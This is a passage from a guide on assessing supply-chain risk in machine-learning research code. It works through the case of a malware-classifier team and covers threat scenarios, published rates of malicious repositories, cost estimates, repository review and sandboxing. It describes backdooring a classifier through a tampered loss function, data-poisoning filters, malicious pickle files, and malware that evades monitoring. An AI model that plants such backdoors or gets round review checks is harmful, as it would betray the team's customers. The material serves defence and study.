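| Machine | A criminal who sells stolen credentials | A dependency of the defence with no fixed version | Publishes a malicious release, which copies the engineer's cloud token when she installs it | A buyer uses the token to download customers' confidential files from the sample store |
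| Machine | An AI agent working on somebody else's task | A package on PyPI that the team's coding assistant adds to the build job | Publishes the package with code that sends out the job's settings | The key for publishing the classifier leaks, and the team can no longer be sure that its releases are genuine |
| Model | A state that spies on one of the team's customers | The hijacked account of the defence's maintainer | Changes the loss function so that the classifier learns to treat malware containing a chosen string as harmless | The state's malware gets past the classifier at every customer |
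| Model | A criminal group that plans to break into the team's customers | The filter, which the group altered before the second engineer copied it | Makes the filter discard harmless samples of a popular installer | The classifier flags the installer as malware so often that customers switch it off, and the group breaks in |

The false-alarm scenario needs no trigger. The team would see its effects but might still take weeks to find the cause, because a classifier can start raising false alarms for many innocent reasons.

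A separate row for another attacker makes sense when that attacker changes how likely the event is or what would stop it. If a criminal planted the same backdoor as the state and sold it, the entry point and the action would be the same, so a note in the existing row would be enough.

NIST also counts poor quality and natural disasters as threats to a supply chain. An accidental bug in the filter could cause the same false alarms, so the team should list accidents too. It should list them separately from attacks, because a test that finds an accidental bug may miss code that somebody hid on purpose.

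### Who should own the assessment

Research code can easily go unreviewed by both the research group and the security team. Security teams often review outside software when someone buys it, because a purchase involves a supplier, a contract and an invoice. Cloning a repository involves none of these, so nothing prompts a review. The researchers may regard the code as an experiment and expect somebody else to check it before it reaches production. In the malware team, the code reached production when an engineer copied two pieces of it, and nobody outside the team had any reason to notice.

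The person responsible for the classifier in production should probably own the risk assessment. Customers will hold that person to account if the classifier fails, whoever caused the failure, and that person can refuse to release a model. The engineer who found the defence knows the code best and should supply much of the information, but she shouldn't be the only one to approve the defence, because she has spent weeks on it and wants it to work. A security specialist should check the scenarios about machines, and someone who understands training should check those about models.

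Each inventory entry still needs its own owner, who keeps the version and credentials up to date. The owner of the whole assessment settles disagreements, finds owners for entries that have none, and decides which risks to accept.

NIST provides templates for recording these roles. MeriTalk's *NIST Updates System-Plan Guidance for Security, Privacy, Supply Chain Risk* describes a set that includes an outline for a supply-chain plan and advice on identifying the people responsible. The set is for federal agencies and their contractors, but a team of six could probably fit the parts it needs on one page.

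Some decisions, such as whether to delay a release that customers are waiting for, will be too large for the team to make. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on describing technology risks in terms of money, mission and reputation, so that executives can compare them with other risks. "A malicious loss function" will mean little to a finance director, so the team could instead write, "Our product could let one attacker's malware into every customer's network, and we might not find out."

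Finally, the owner needs to hear about new research code early enough to act. The team could agree that an engineer adds an entry before running a repository for the first time, which takes a few minutes, and tells the owner before any part of it, including a pasted function, enters the production codebase. The second step is more important because the code then gets access to production data and its output starts reaching customers.

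## Estimating likelihood and loss

To decide which of the malware team's scenarios deserve money, the person who owns the assessment needs to estimate how likely each one is and how much loss it would cause. For attacks on a machine, the owner can start with studies in which researchers searched for malicious repositories or models. None of these studies sampled the code released with machine-learning papers, so the owner needs to know what each one counted.

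### Malicious exploits on GitHub

In April 2022, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya of Leiden University downloaded 47,313 GitHub repositories containing proof-of-concept exploits for vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2021. Their paper, *How security professionals are being attacked* (2022), reported that 4,893 of the repositories, or 10.3%, showed signs of malicious intent.

Exploits attack something by design, so an ordinary malware detector would flag many honest ones. The researchers instead looked for things an honest exploit doesn't need, such as a fixed public internet address, since its author can't know which system a user will test. They also checked Windows programs in the repositories with VirusTotal and decoded text that might hide commands.

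In June 2023 the researchers revised the 10.3% figure to 1.9%, or 899 of 47,285 repositories. Much of the difference seems to come from how they counted internet addresses. In the first version, 2,864 addresses matched public blacklists, while the revision counted only 22 as malicious. An address can appear in a comment or help text without the program ever contacting it. The 899 still include 41 repositories linked to another researcher's experiment, which measured how many people run exploits without reading them.

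The same group made a more careful estimate in *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025). They collected exploits twice more in 2024 and removed exact duplicates, which reduced 92,602 repositories to 20,423. VirusTotal and a similar service flagged something in 1,973 of these, close to the original 10%. But an experienced analyst then checked a random sample by hand. In the sample, 312 repositories contained programs or web addresses, and the analyst confirmed that 33 of them were malicious, or about 10.5%. The researchers applied this share to all 4,839 repositories with programs or web addresses:

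4,839 × 10.5% ≈ 508 malicious repositories

508 ÷ 20,423 ≈ 2.5% of the whole collection

VirusTotal had flagged 281 programs and web addresses in the sample, but the analyst checked them by hand and rejected 238 as probable false alarms. An owner who reads that a scanner flagged 10% of some collection should therefore find out whether anyone checked the results.

El Yadmani and colleagues regard 2.5% as a lower bound, because the analyst didn't assess encoded text, numerical internet addresses, or anything that VirusTotal had cleared. The analyst also read 100 repositories in which the group's tool had found nothing suspicious. None was malicious, but with a sample of that size, the true share of malicious repositories among those the tool cleared could still be up to about 3%.

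### Research software and shared models

Hegewald and Beyer's study of 3,248 projects is closer to the team's situation because it covers research software, but it measures how well projects are protected. They used OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that runs 18 automatic checks on a repository and combines the results into a score out of 10. The average score was 3.5, and the tool's developers recommend at least 7. Nearly 70% of projects scored zero for branch protection, the settings that stop people from overwriting or deleting the main version of the code. The tool found published releases for only 14% of projects, and 97% of those projects scored zero for signing their releases.

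A low Scorecard score means that an attacker would meet few obstacles, but it doesn't mean that anyone has attacked. Hegewald and Beyer note that earlier researchers had limited success in predicting even the number of vulnerabilities from Scorecard results. The team can't convert 3.5 out of 10 into a probability, but the score is a reason not to assume that academic code is safer than other code.

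Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted model repositories that include custom code. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) did. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other large sites. All 42 repositories on the two smallest sites, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, included custom code.

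This share may vary with the type of model. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the models with custom code are for text generation, so an engineer looking for a language model may encounter custom code more often than 1.74% suggests.

Siddiq and colleagues then identified the Python files that could run while a model loads, about 67,000 of 128,000, and scanned them. On Hugging Face, a tool that looks for risky coding habits flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were assert statements, which programmers commonly use to check their own assumptions. Another tool, which compares files with known malware patterns, flagged 7.0%, but more than four fifths of its matches were for a 3D graphics format. Neither percentage therefore measures how much custom code is malicious, and the study has no figure for that.

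In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) spent three months running a detector for malicious code on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. They identified 91 of 705,991 models as malicious, about one in 7,800 (0.013%). They also found nine malicious files among 6,578 dataset loading scripts, which are programs that prepare a dataset for use. This share, 0.14%, is roughly ten times the share for models.

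Both shares are rough estimates. About 133,000 of the model repositories contained no model, which lowers the first share. Some of the flagged code was written by researchers as a demonstration, which raises both. Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged behaviour such as stealing passwords or giving an outsider control of the machine, so it would have missed a malicious loss function.

### From measured rates to a range

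Two differences suggest that the rate is probably lower for machine-learning paper repositories than for these populations. Attackers publish where they expect victims, and people who test security are easier targets because they run a lot of unfamiliar code and expect it to trigger antivirus warnings. An exploit repository may also belong to an account opened last week, whereas a conference paper has named authors with reputations to lose.

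Other differences could make the risk higher. Researchers who scan repositories may miss an attack like ChocoPoC, in which the malicious code was in a dependency of a dependency. The team's engineers also run many packages for every repository they clone, and any of those packages could be malicious.

The team can't work out how far these effects cancel, so it should use a range for the rate. The range should be wide enough that the owner would be surprised if the true rate fell above or below it. The owner should write down a reason for each end so that somebody can challenge it later.

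For this example, the team chooses 0.2% to 1%. The low end is slightly above the share for dataset loading scripts, to allow for attacks that scanners miss. The high end is less than half the share for exploits, because exploits probably attract more attackers. Both figures are invented, and the studies don't establish either.

A range is often enough when estimating likelihood or loss. If the team would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it doesn't need a better estimate. Otherwise, the owner at least knows which number to investigate.

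### The cost and benefit of isolation

Suppose that the team is deciding whether to run new repositories on an isolated machine that holds nothing worth stealing. All the figures here are invented:

- The team runs 30 new repositories a year.
- Between 0.2% and 1% of them are malicious.
- Engineers execute half of the malicious ones before anyone notices.
- A compromise costs $400,000 if cloud credentials are within reach, and $20,000 in isolation.
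- Isolation costs $15,000 a year.

Estimating the loss takes as much care as estimating the likelihood. The $400,000 loss might consist of $90,000 for outside investigators, $60,000 in staff time to replace keys and rebuild systems, $110,000 to notify customers and pay lawyers, and $140,000 in cancelled contracts. On the isolated machine, the attacker finds no token for the sample store, so the team pays only to check what happened and rebuild the machine.

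The first step is the chance that one new repository leads to a compromise:

Low end: 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.1%

High end: 1% × 0.5 = 0.5%

The next step is the chance of at least one compromise in a year. The easiest way to find it is to calculate the chance that all 30 repositories cause no trouble and subtract that from 1:

Low end: 1 − 0.999³⁰ = 1 − 0.970 = 3.0%

High end: 1 − 0.995³⁰ = 1 − 0.860 = 14.0%

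Multiplying by 30 would give 3% and 15%. The second answer is slightly too high because it counts a year with two compromises twice.

Isolation reduces the cost of a compromise by $400,000 − $20,000 = $380,000. The average saving per year, using unrounded probabilities, is:

Low end: 2.96% × $380,000 ≈ $11,200

High end: 13.96% × $380,000 ≈ $53,000

After paying $15,000 for isolation, the team is about $3,800 a year worse off at the low end and $38,000 better off at the high end. To find the point at which isolation starts to pay, the owner works backwards. The yearly chance of a compromise has to be at least

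$15,000 ÷ $380,000 = 3.95%

For 30 repositories, this means a chance per repository of

1 − (1 − 0.0395)^(1/30) ≈ 0.134%

Since engineers run only half of the malicious repositories, the malicious share has to be twice that figure, or about 0.27%. The team only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below 0.27%, and most of the team's range is above it.

The owner can test the other inputs in the same way. With only 10 repositories a year, the saving falls to between $3,800 and $18,600, and isolation is hard to justify on these figures. With 30, isolation is justified only if it saves more than about $507,000 per compromise at the low end of the malicious share, or about $107,000 at the high end. If nobody is sure about the $140,000 for cancelled contracts, it may be worth asking the sales department before discussing the share of malicious repositories further.

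Using a rate from the wrong population can greatly change the result. The next table shows the results of the same calculation with four published rates and the other inputs unchanged.

| Borrowed malicious share | What it describes | Yearly chance of compromise | Average yearly saving from isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013% | Models on Hugging Face | 0.2% | $700 |
| 0.14% | Dataset loading scripts on Hugging Face | 2.1% | $7,900 |
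| 2.5% | Unique exploit repositories on GitHub | 31% | $119,000 |
| 10.3% | The superseded figure for exploits | 80% | $302,000 |

People could cite a publication for whichever decision they wanted, using the first row to reject isolation or the last row to justify buying it.

An average loss of $11,200 a year also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. In most years the team will lose nothing, and in a few it will lose $400,000. If a loss of that size would close the company, paying $15,000 a year may be sensible even at the low end of the range, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

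### Matrices and calculations in money

Many organisations use a likelihood-impact matrix instead. They sort each risk into a band for likelihood and a band for loss, and read a rating from the cell where the two meet. A small matrix for the malware team might look like this:

| Yearly likelihood | Loss under $50,000 | Loss of $50,000 to $500,000 | Loss over $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
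| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known criticism of this method, showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. In the matrix above, an 11% chance of losing $60,000 in a year is High, and a 9% chance of losing $450,000 is only Medium, although the first costs $6,600 a year on average and the second costs $40,500.

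Cox also objected that matrices give very different risks the same rating. A 1.5% chance of losing $60,000 is also Medium, although its average cost is $900 a year, one forty-fifth that of the larger Medium risk. He found that matrices perform worst when the rarer events are the more damaging ones, which is largely true of this team's scenarios.

The ratings also don't show whether isolation is worth paying for. Across the team's range, a compromise rates Medium to High with credentials within reach and Low to Medium with isolation. The owner learns that isolation lowers the rating by one level, but not whether that is worth $15,000.

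Defenders of matrices reply that matrices suit sparse data. If nobody knows whether a likelihood is 2% or 8%, calculating a loss to the nearest hundred dollars gives a false impression of precision, while "1% to 10%" accurately reflects what is known. A matrix is also quick to use, and people who wouldn't check a formula can still debate whether a risk belongs in the top row.

A risk matrix is good enough for sorting a long list. Hegewald and Beyer used one sensibly, and dollar figures would have added little to their analysis. They separately judged how easily researchers could adopt each of Scorecard's checks, agreed on a rating, and plotted it against the risk level that Scorecard assigns. They then recommended three practices that were easy to adopt and addressed high risks: branch protection, restricted permissions for automated jobs, and signed releases.

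But sparse data is a weaker argument for matrices than it seems, because putting a risk in the "1% to 10%" row is also an estimate and needs some grounds. A calculation with a range expresses the same uncertainty and also shows whether it affects the decision. The malware team could use a matrix to choose which scenarios to examine first, and a calculation to decide whether to pay for something.

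### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation works best for attackers who publish something harmful and wait for anyone to run it, and is much less useful for an attacker who has chosen a victim. A state that wants its malware to get past the team's classifier can find out which defence the team uses, perhaps from the planned blog post, and concentrate on that defence's repository. The chance of such an attack depends on who the team's customers are and what access to them is worth, and a count of malicious repositories on GitHub contains almost no information about either.

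One attacker can also make a base rate out of date. Datadog Security Labs traced dozens of malicious exploit repositories to an attacker it calls MUT-1244. Legitimate lists of exploits, such as Feedly's threat intelligence pages, automatically included several of the repositories because of their names, and this made them look more trustworthy. El Yadmani and colleagues later tested their tool on 49 of these repositories and noted that their collection contained none of them. A team that relied on the collection's average rate would have had no warning of the campaign.

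A second weakness is that the formula treats the 30 repositories as independent, although they share dependencies. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of causing a compromise in a given year. If the chances are independent, the team has a 14% chance of at least one compromise and about a 1% chance of two or more. If all the risk comes from one package that all 30 repositories install, the chance of a compromise is only 0.5%, but it would affect every repository at once. The average number of compromised repositories is 0.15 in both cases. The team would need a very different response in the second case, because it couldn't switch to another repository while it dealt with the compromise.

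A malicious release of a popular package may hit thousands of companies in the same week, so outside investigators who normally charge $90,000 may be unavailable or charge more. A loss estimate based on one ordinary incident is too low for such an event.

Likelihood is hardest to estimate for corrupted models. None of these studies tested whether training code planted a backdoor, so the owner has no base rate.

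The loss is just as uncertain. An attacker may plant a backdoor and never use it, and the team loses nothing. Or the attacker may use it three years later against one customer, who may never find out why the classifier missed the file. In the worst case, every customer could let in the same malware in one night. An average of these outcomes would depend almost entirely on the probability the owner gave the worst one, which the owner has no data to estimate. The estimated savings from isolation don't include any of these losses, since an isolated machine can still produce a backdoored model.

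### Recording a risk without a number

The owner may enter a token likelihood, such as 0.1%, just because the form has a box for it. A year later nobody will remember that it was a guess, and someone may multiply it by a loss and compare the result with better estimates. Leaving the box empty is also risky, because a spreadsheet that adds up the yearly losses will treat the empty cell as zero.

It is better to write "not estimated" and give the reason. The rest of the entry should contain enough for a decision. For the scenario in which a state hijacks the maintainer's account, the team might write:

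| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Someone takes over the maintainer's account and changes the loss function, so that the classifier accepts malware containing a chosen string |
| Likelihood | Not estimated. Nobody has counted malicious loss functions in published code, and the attacker may choose this team deliberately |
| Loss | Not estimated. At best nobody uses the backdoor. At worst it exposes every customer, possibly for years |
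| Evidence | The attack works in laboratories. The team knows of no confirmed case in published research code |
| What would change this entry | The authors report a stolen account, somebody finds tampered training code in another project, or several missed files contain the same unexplained string |
| Decision | No release of a classifier trained with this code until someone who understands training has read the training loop |
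| Decided by | The owner of the assessment |
| Next review | 1 April 2027, or earlier if any of the listed events happens |

The row on what would change the entry partly makes up for the missing estimate. A team would normally revise an estimate as evidence came in. Without one, the team has to decide in advance what evidence would make it reconsider the entry.

The owner can still use arithmetic to ask how likely the event would have to be for a precaution to pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a yearly review of the training code costs $10,000 and would catch half of all backdoors, and that a backdoor in the released product would cost at least $2 million. The review pays if the yearly chance of such a backdoor is above

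$10,000 ÷ ($2,000,000 × 0.5) = 1%

The owner should label this 1% as a threshold so that nobody mistakes it for an estimate. People who can't say whether the chance is 0.01% or 3% may still agree on whether 1% seems too high for a team with their customers. If they can't agree on that either, the owner has to decide without a number and should record that in the entry.

Risks of this kind belong on a separate list beside the total for the risks the team has estimated. The owner's report to the company's managers should show both on the same page. For example, it could list an average yearly loss of $12,000 to $56,000 from stolen credentials if the team doesn't isolate new code, and below it one risk that has no figure but could affect every customer.

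## Examining a repository before running it

The malware team has decided not to release a classifier trained with the defence's code until someone who understands training has read the training loop. Reading it is slow, so it should come last, after quicker checks that might rule the repository out. The other checks roughly follow the order in which the code would get control of a machine. Until the examination is over, nobody should install a package, import it or load a model file except on an isolated machine.

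| Step | What to look at | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin and account history | The link in the paper, the archived copy, the accounts that changed the code | An impostor's copy, or changes by a new or stolen account |
| 2. Dependencies | Every package that pip would fetch | Unfamiliar packages, missing versions, clashing names |
| 3. Install scripts | setup.py, start-up files, build jobs | Commands that run before any training |
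| 4. Serialized files | Weights, caches, saved datasets | Files that can run code when a program loads them |
| 5. Network calls | Addresses in the code, and encoded text that may hide them | Theft of data, or later downloads of malicious code |
| 6. Training loop and loss | Everything that touches samples, labels, the loss, gradients or weights | A backdoor, or a leak of training data |

The engineer should follow the paper's link to the repository, because anyone can publish a copy under a similar name. She can then list the accounts that have changed the code since the authors archived it. A repository's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. El Yadmani and colleagues report that the accounts behind one malicious campaign promoted each other's repositories by starring them and opening issues.

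Pip's `--dry-run` option lists the packages pip would install without installing them. Adding `--only-binary :all:` stops pip from running build scripts. Pip then reports an error for any package that exists only as source code, and somebody has to read that code. The engineer should also open `requirements.txt` herself. In one artifact, the file used an unusual text encoding, and an automatic check wrongly reported that a vulnerable package wasn't listed.

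Build jobs need attention if the team plans to copy them. Many refer to third-party tools by a label such as "v3", which the tool's owner can move to different code at any time. One research artifact had a job that wrote code-signing keys into its working folder and then ran a tool referenced by such a label.

A file's name doesn't reliably show its format, but its first few bytes usually do. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) used these bytes to sort model files by format in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. For example, a file that starts with the byte 0x80 is probably a pickle. They also showed that an attacker can put a command in an ONNX file's metadata. The command runs only if a script extracts and executes it, so the engineer has to read the loading script as well as check the format.

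A hardcoded internet address is less suspicious in machine-learning research code than in an exploit, because legitimate research code often downloads data and weights. The engineer should therefore check whether the paper or the readme explains each address.

### What scanners find in honest code

Scanners can do part of this work, but many of their findings are harmless. Rani and co-author Christian Rossow started with 2,268 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, NDSS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and USENIX Security). They obtained 1,388 artifacts that contained code and ran two scanners on them. Semgrep searches source code for risky constructions. Trivy checks dependencies against lists of known vulnerabilities and looks for passwords and keys left in files. The scanners produced 132,431 distinct findings, about 95 per artifact.

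The most widespread problem was unsafe deserialization, the weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. The scanners reported it in 611 artifacts, or 44%. They reported possible operating-system command injection in 400. These counts include false alarms.

Rani and Rossow checked how many findings matter by examining five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types, all from different artifacts. Of these 250 findings, 138 were false alarms and 112 (44.80%) were security-relevant. The sample covers only common types, so this share isn't an estimate for all 132,431 findings. In 102 of the 112, the code was unsafe but the researchers couldn't establish that untrusted data would reach it. They found a plausible route for an attacker in the other ten, or 4% of the sample.

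Two examples show why the same warning can indicate different risks. Both programs cache results in a pickle file and reload them later to save time. One stores the pickle next to an input file that research groups often exchange, and loads it before verifying a checksum. Anyone who shares an input file can therefore include a malicious pickle, and the check comes too late to stop it. The other program has the same unsafe code, but normal use never runs the part that reads the file.

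The study covers honest mistakes and excludes attackers who edit the code, so its results don't show how well scanners find something planted on purpose.

### How well SAFE sorts the findings

Rani and Rossow also built SAFE, a program that uses a language model to separate relevant findings from false alarms. The model receives a scanner's report and can read the repository with 20 tools, none of which runs or changes the code. It looks for evidence about who controls the input, whether the code runs in normal use, and what an attacker would need.

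SAFE agreed with the researchers' labels 94.40% of the time when it used Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement was 81.5% when the same model received the relevant files in a single batch and couldn't search for more. GLM-5.2, a cheaper model, used the search tools for just two of the 250 findings and agreed with the labels 59.6% of the time.

SAFE's F1-score with Sonnet 5 was 93.60%. This score combines precision, the share of SAFE's alarms that were correct, with recall, the share of relevant findings that it caught:

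F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

= 2 × 0.953 × 0.919 ÷ (0.953 + 0.919) ≈ 0.936

SAFE gave no verdict on one finding. For the other 249, the published percentages fit 102 correct alarms, 9 misses, 5 false alarms and 133 correct dismissals. If 44.8% of 1,000 findings were relevant, there would be 448 relevant findings and 552 false alarms from the scanners. At the same error rates, SAFE would make these mistakes:

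Relevant findings missed: 448 × 9/111 ≈ 36

False alarms let through: 552 × 5/138 = 20

About four more would get no verdict. The misses could include some of the most serious findings. In a separate test with three labels, SAFE with Sonnet 5 correctly labelled only four of the ten findings that had a plausible attack route. With GPT-5.6, it correctly labelled nine, but it also wrongly gave six other findings the same label.

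The best version of SAFE cost about 23 cents per finding, or roughly $22 for an artifact with 95 findings. At that price, the malware team could reasonably use it to decide what to read first, but not to clear a repository, because SAFE assesses only what the scanners report.

### Tools that look for deliberate harm

El Yadmani and colleagues built SecurePoC to look for malicious code in exploit repositories. It extracts compiled programs, web addresses, IP addresses and text in two encodings that can hide commands. It then looks up the programs and addresses in services such as VirusTotal, and an analyst decides whether the code is malicious.

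The tool processed 19,761 repositories in about six hours. Among repositories where it found anything, the median had 414 lines of code and two suspicious items, so using the tool saves a lot of reading. Many of the items are harmless, however. In the sample the analyst checked by hand, 42 of 160 supposed IP addresses were version numbers. VirusTotal's warnings also need checking, since the analyst rejected most of them.

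There is less evidence on what SecurePoC misses. None of the 100 repositories that the analyst read after the tool had passed them was malicious, but three contained encoded material that it should have extracted. Datadog's researchers then tried it on 49 repositories from the MUT-1244 campaign, whose attacker hid commands in three ways:

- In a Python script, as encoded text. SecurePoC decoded the command.
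- Inside a program file. SecurePoC flagged the file.
- In a settings file of more than 45,000 lines. SecurePoC flagged only harmless strings, though the researchers thought the file's length would make any analyst suspicious.

El Yadmani and colleagues give no detection rate for the 49. They warn that the tool may miss encrypted code and old addresses that no longer appear on blacklists.

Another approach is to load a model on an isolated machine and watch what happens. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. Harmless models make similar system calls to one another when they load, and again when they make predictions, so the researchers used 600 models they generated and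 about 1,000 from Hugging Face to write a short list of permitted actions for each framework and phase. RE-MOAT reports any action that isn't on the list, so it can catch previously unseen attacks.

It detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the study, including four that used a weakness in Keras that was not yet public. The researchers then used it to load 77,974 models from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and they confirmed by hand that all of them were malicious. They don't report checking the others, so nobody knows how many it missed. They had to leave out 12% of the models they had collected because those needed extra packages.

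In a third test, on 334 models, most of which an earlier study had labelled, the result depended on the definition of "malicious". Under Digregorio and colleagues' definition, RE-MOAT missed none of 59 malicious models and raised no false alarms. ModelScan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, missed five and wrongly flagged 35 harmless models. With labels closer to those of the earlier study, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80, or 26%. Eighteen of those 21 only printed a message, which shows that a file can run code but does no damage.

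RE-MOAT has no protection against malware that detects the monitoring and stays inactive. The researchers know of no model that does this, but ChocoPoC's library already used a related trick, acting only when run as part of the exploit. RE-MOAT also has no list of permitted actions for training, which is when the malware team would run the defence.

### Why these tools miss a tampered loss

Every step of a malicious loss function, such as copying samples or changing labels, also occurs in legitimate training code. The function contains no address or encoded command for SecurePoC to extract, no vulnerable package for Trivy to look up, and usually nothing that matches a Semgrep rule.

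A backdoor can enter a model's weights without any unusual system calls, because matrix operations don't generate them. Digregorio and colleagues give this as one reason why monitoring a large model's predictions adds little delay. They explicitly leave attacks on a model's predictions outside their threat model.

The code is malicious because its calculation differs from the one the user wanted. A person or program has to know what the loss should be to recognise that. Language models could in principle work this out, but the two that Li and colleagues used as auditors missed the secret-stealing code every time.

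### Comparing the loss with the paper

The best available description of the intended loss is usually the equation in the paper. For the malware team's defence, it might be:

loss = loss on trusted samples − w × loss on set-aside samples

The minus sign makes the model worse at reproducing the labels of the suspicious samples, which is how it unlearns them. The number w controls how strong this effect is.

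The reader should first find the code for each term in the paper's loss equation, then find a reason in the paper for every line of code that affects the loss. The second check is more likely to expose an attack, because a malicious loss function can contain everything in the equation and add something extra. Lines deserve particular attention if they run the model a second time, change labels, subtract a constant copy of a value, or depend on how far training has progressed, though all of these also have legitimate uses.

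A researcher can check her reading of a repository's loss code by writing the paper's equation as a short function of her own, then running both versions on the same model and batch. She should compare the gradients as well as the loss, because the hidden loss devised by Li and colleagues cancels out of the reported loss but still changes the gradient. She should repeat the test late in training, since a blind attack can stay inactive until the loss flattens. *Blind Backdoors* proposes a signed computational graph that would make a similar comparison at every training step.

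Differences between paper and code are often innocent. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies from GitHub issues and attempts to reproduce papers, and 24% of them concerned the loss. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists 238 contradictions, though nobody has validated the list by hand, and separately mentions a learning rate that was ten times higher in the code than in the paper. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the authors a question, and waiting for their answer adds time to the examination.

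Automating the comparison doesn't yet work well enough. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 language models, and the best two found only 46.7% of the real discrepancies. The models had particular trouble with code that does something the paper doesn't mention, which is how an extra malicious term would appear. Newer models may do better, but the discrepancies in this test were honest ones, and nobody had tried to hide them.

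### Independent training and line-by-line review

The team could also write its own implementation from the paper and train the classifier with that. Comparing the two models' accuracy wouldn't expose a backdoor, but the model that customers receive would be produced without the repository's code, provided that whoever writes the new version doesn't copy from it. The attempt may fail, as Raff's experience shows.

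Reviewing changes line by line works best when the team already trusts an earlier version. Without a trusted version, someone has to read all the code. The median codebase in *SciCoQA* has about 39,000 tokens, or perhaps 4,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading it would take 20 hours, not counting dependencies.

The costs in this table are invented, but they suggest how the three methods compare for a team of six.

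| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the loss with the paper | Two days for someone who understands training | Tampering elsewhere, such as in the code that loads samples |
| Train with an independent implementation | Three weeks of work and another training run | Tampering in packages that both versions use |
| Review every change | 20 hours for the first reading, then an hour per 200 changed lines | Anything the reviewer doesn't recognise as harmful |

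For most teams, comparing the loss is the best place to start, because it takes little effort and a few lines in the loss can do the most damage. An independent implementation makes sense when a backdoor would be very harmful and the method is simple enough to rewrite.

### Run, restrict or reject

An examination should end in one of three decisions. "Run" means the team may use the code as planned, including in production. "Restrict" means the code may run only on an isolated machine and nothing it produces goes to customers. "Reject" means nobody runs it.

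The malware team examines the version in its inventory, commit 7c41e0b. The engineer has already run it with her cloud token within reach, so if the team finds code that could have stolen the token, it will have to replace the token as well as reject the code. The invented results are:

| Step | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The paper links to this repository, but the commit is 14 changes newer than the archived copy. An account with no other activity made two of those changes | Read both changes first |
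| Dependencies | 61 packages, all familiar except a small one that draws charts | Remove the charts |
| Install scripts | One package exists only as source code. Its setup.py compiles a file and does nothing else | Accept |
| Serialized files | The weights are in a pickle file | Load them with weights_only=True in an up-to-date PyTorch |
| Network calls | Two documented downloads, and a service that receives training statistics | Switch off the statistics |
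| Training loop and loss | The equation has two terms and the code has three. The extra term runs the model on altered copies of each batch | Ask the authors |

The unknown account added the third term, with the comment "improves stability". This could be true, since some legitimate methods train a model to give the same answer when an input changes slightly, and their code looks much like this. The reviewer can't tell whether the term is legitimate, and the authors haven't replied.

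The archived copy has only the two terms in the equation. The reviewer also compares the fragments in the team's production code with the repository's history and finds that the second engineer copied them before the unknown account made its changes. The fragments total 180 lines, and she reads all of them.

The team therefore makes a separate decision about each item:

- **Commit 7c41e0b:** reject, unless the authors explain the third term and the reviewer accepts the explanation.
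- **The archived copy:** restrict. It matches the equation, but nobody has read the rest of its code or its 61 packages.
- **The copied filter and training loop:** run. The owner of the assessment records that the reviewer may have missed something and accepts that risk.
- **The pretrained weights:** restrict. Loading them safely protects the machine, but reading code can't show whether the weights already contain a backdoor. The team will spend the extra days training the production classifier from scratch.

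## Choosing controls

After examining the defence, the malware team knows which parts to reject, restrict or run, but even the approved parts carry some risk. Risk managers distinguish four ways to treat a risk: avoid, reduce, share or accept it. A team can use all four on one repository.

Avoiding a risk means giving up whatever causes it. The team could write its own version of the defence from the paper and never run the authors' code. The packages that version imports would still be a risk, however, and a faulty version might not stop poisoned samples. The team could also go without the defence, but it would then be fully exposed to poisoned samples from strangers.

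Controls reduce risk by making an attack less likely or less harmful. Pinning packages makes users less likely to install a malicious release, and running code on an isolated machine reduces what such a release can steal.

Sharing a risk means somebody else bears part of the loss. Researchers who publish code rarely will, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability. The team could instead pay a company to maintain a version of the defence, under a contract that sets out who is responsible for what, as NCSC-NZ and its partners advise for suppliers of AI systems. It could also buy insurance, which might pay for investigators and lawyers after a theft. The team should ask the insurer whether the policy covers customers' losses from a backdoored classifier.

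Accepting a risk means going ahead and bearing the loss if it comes. For example, an engineer might try out a repository on an isolated machine without reading its 61 packages. The decision to accept a risk has to be made and written down by someone with the authority to refuse it, or the team is ignoring the risk.

### Sandboxes and blocked networks

A sandbox limits the files, credentials and networks a program can reach. Teams usually build one from a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is harder to escape from.

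A container or cloud machine protects only what the team keeps out of it. Engineers often weaken a container by sharing their home folder with it, or by passing in a cloud token so that a script can fetch data. Cloud machines need particular care because many providers give credentials to any program on the machine that requests them from a local address. The team should therefore give the machine's cloud account no permissions.

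Sometimes the code needs a credential. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, such as a token that can read a single folder for an hour.

The PyTorch malware of 2022 would have found no SSH keys to copy in a sandbox without credentials, but it could still have taken any malware samples the engineer had put there for training. To prevent that, the team blocks outgoing connections. The block has to include DNS lookups, because the PyTorch malware sent files out through them. Exceptions for well-known websites are risky, since ChocoPoC received its instructions through an ordinary mapping service.

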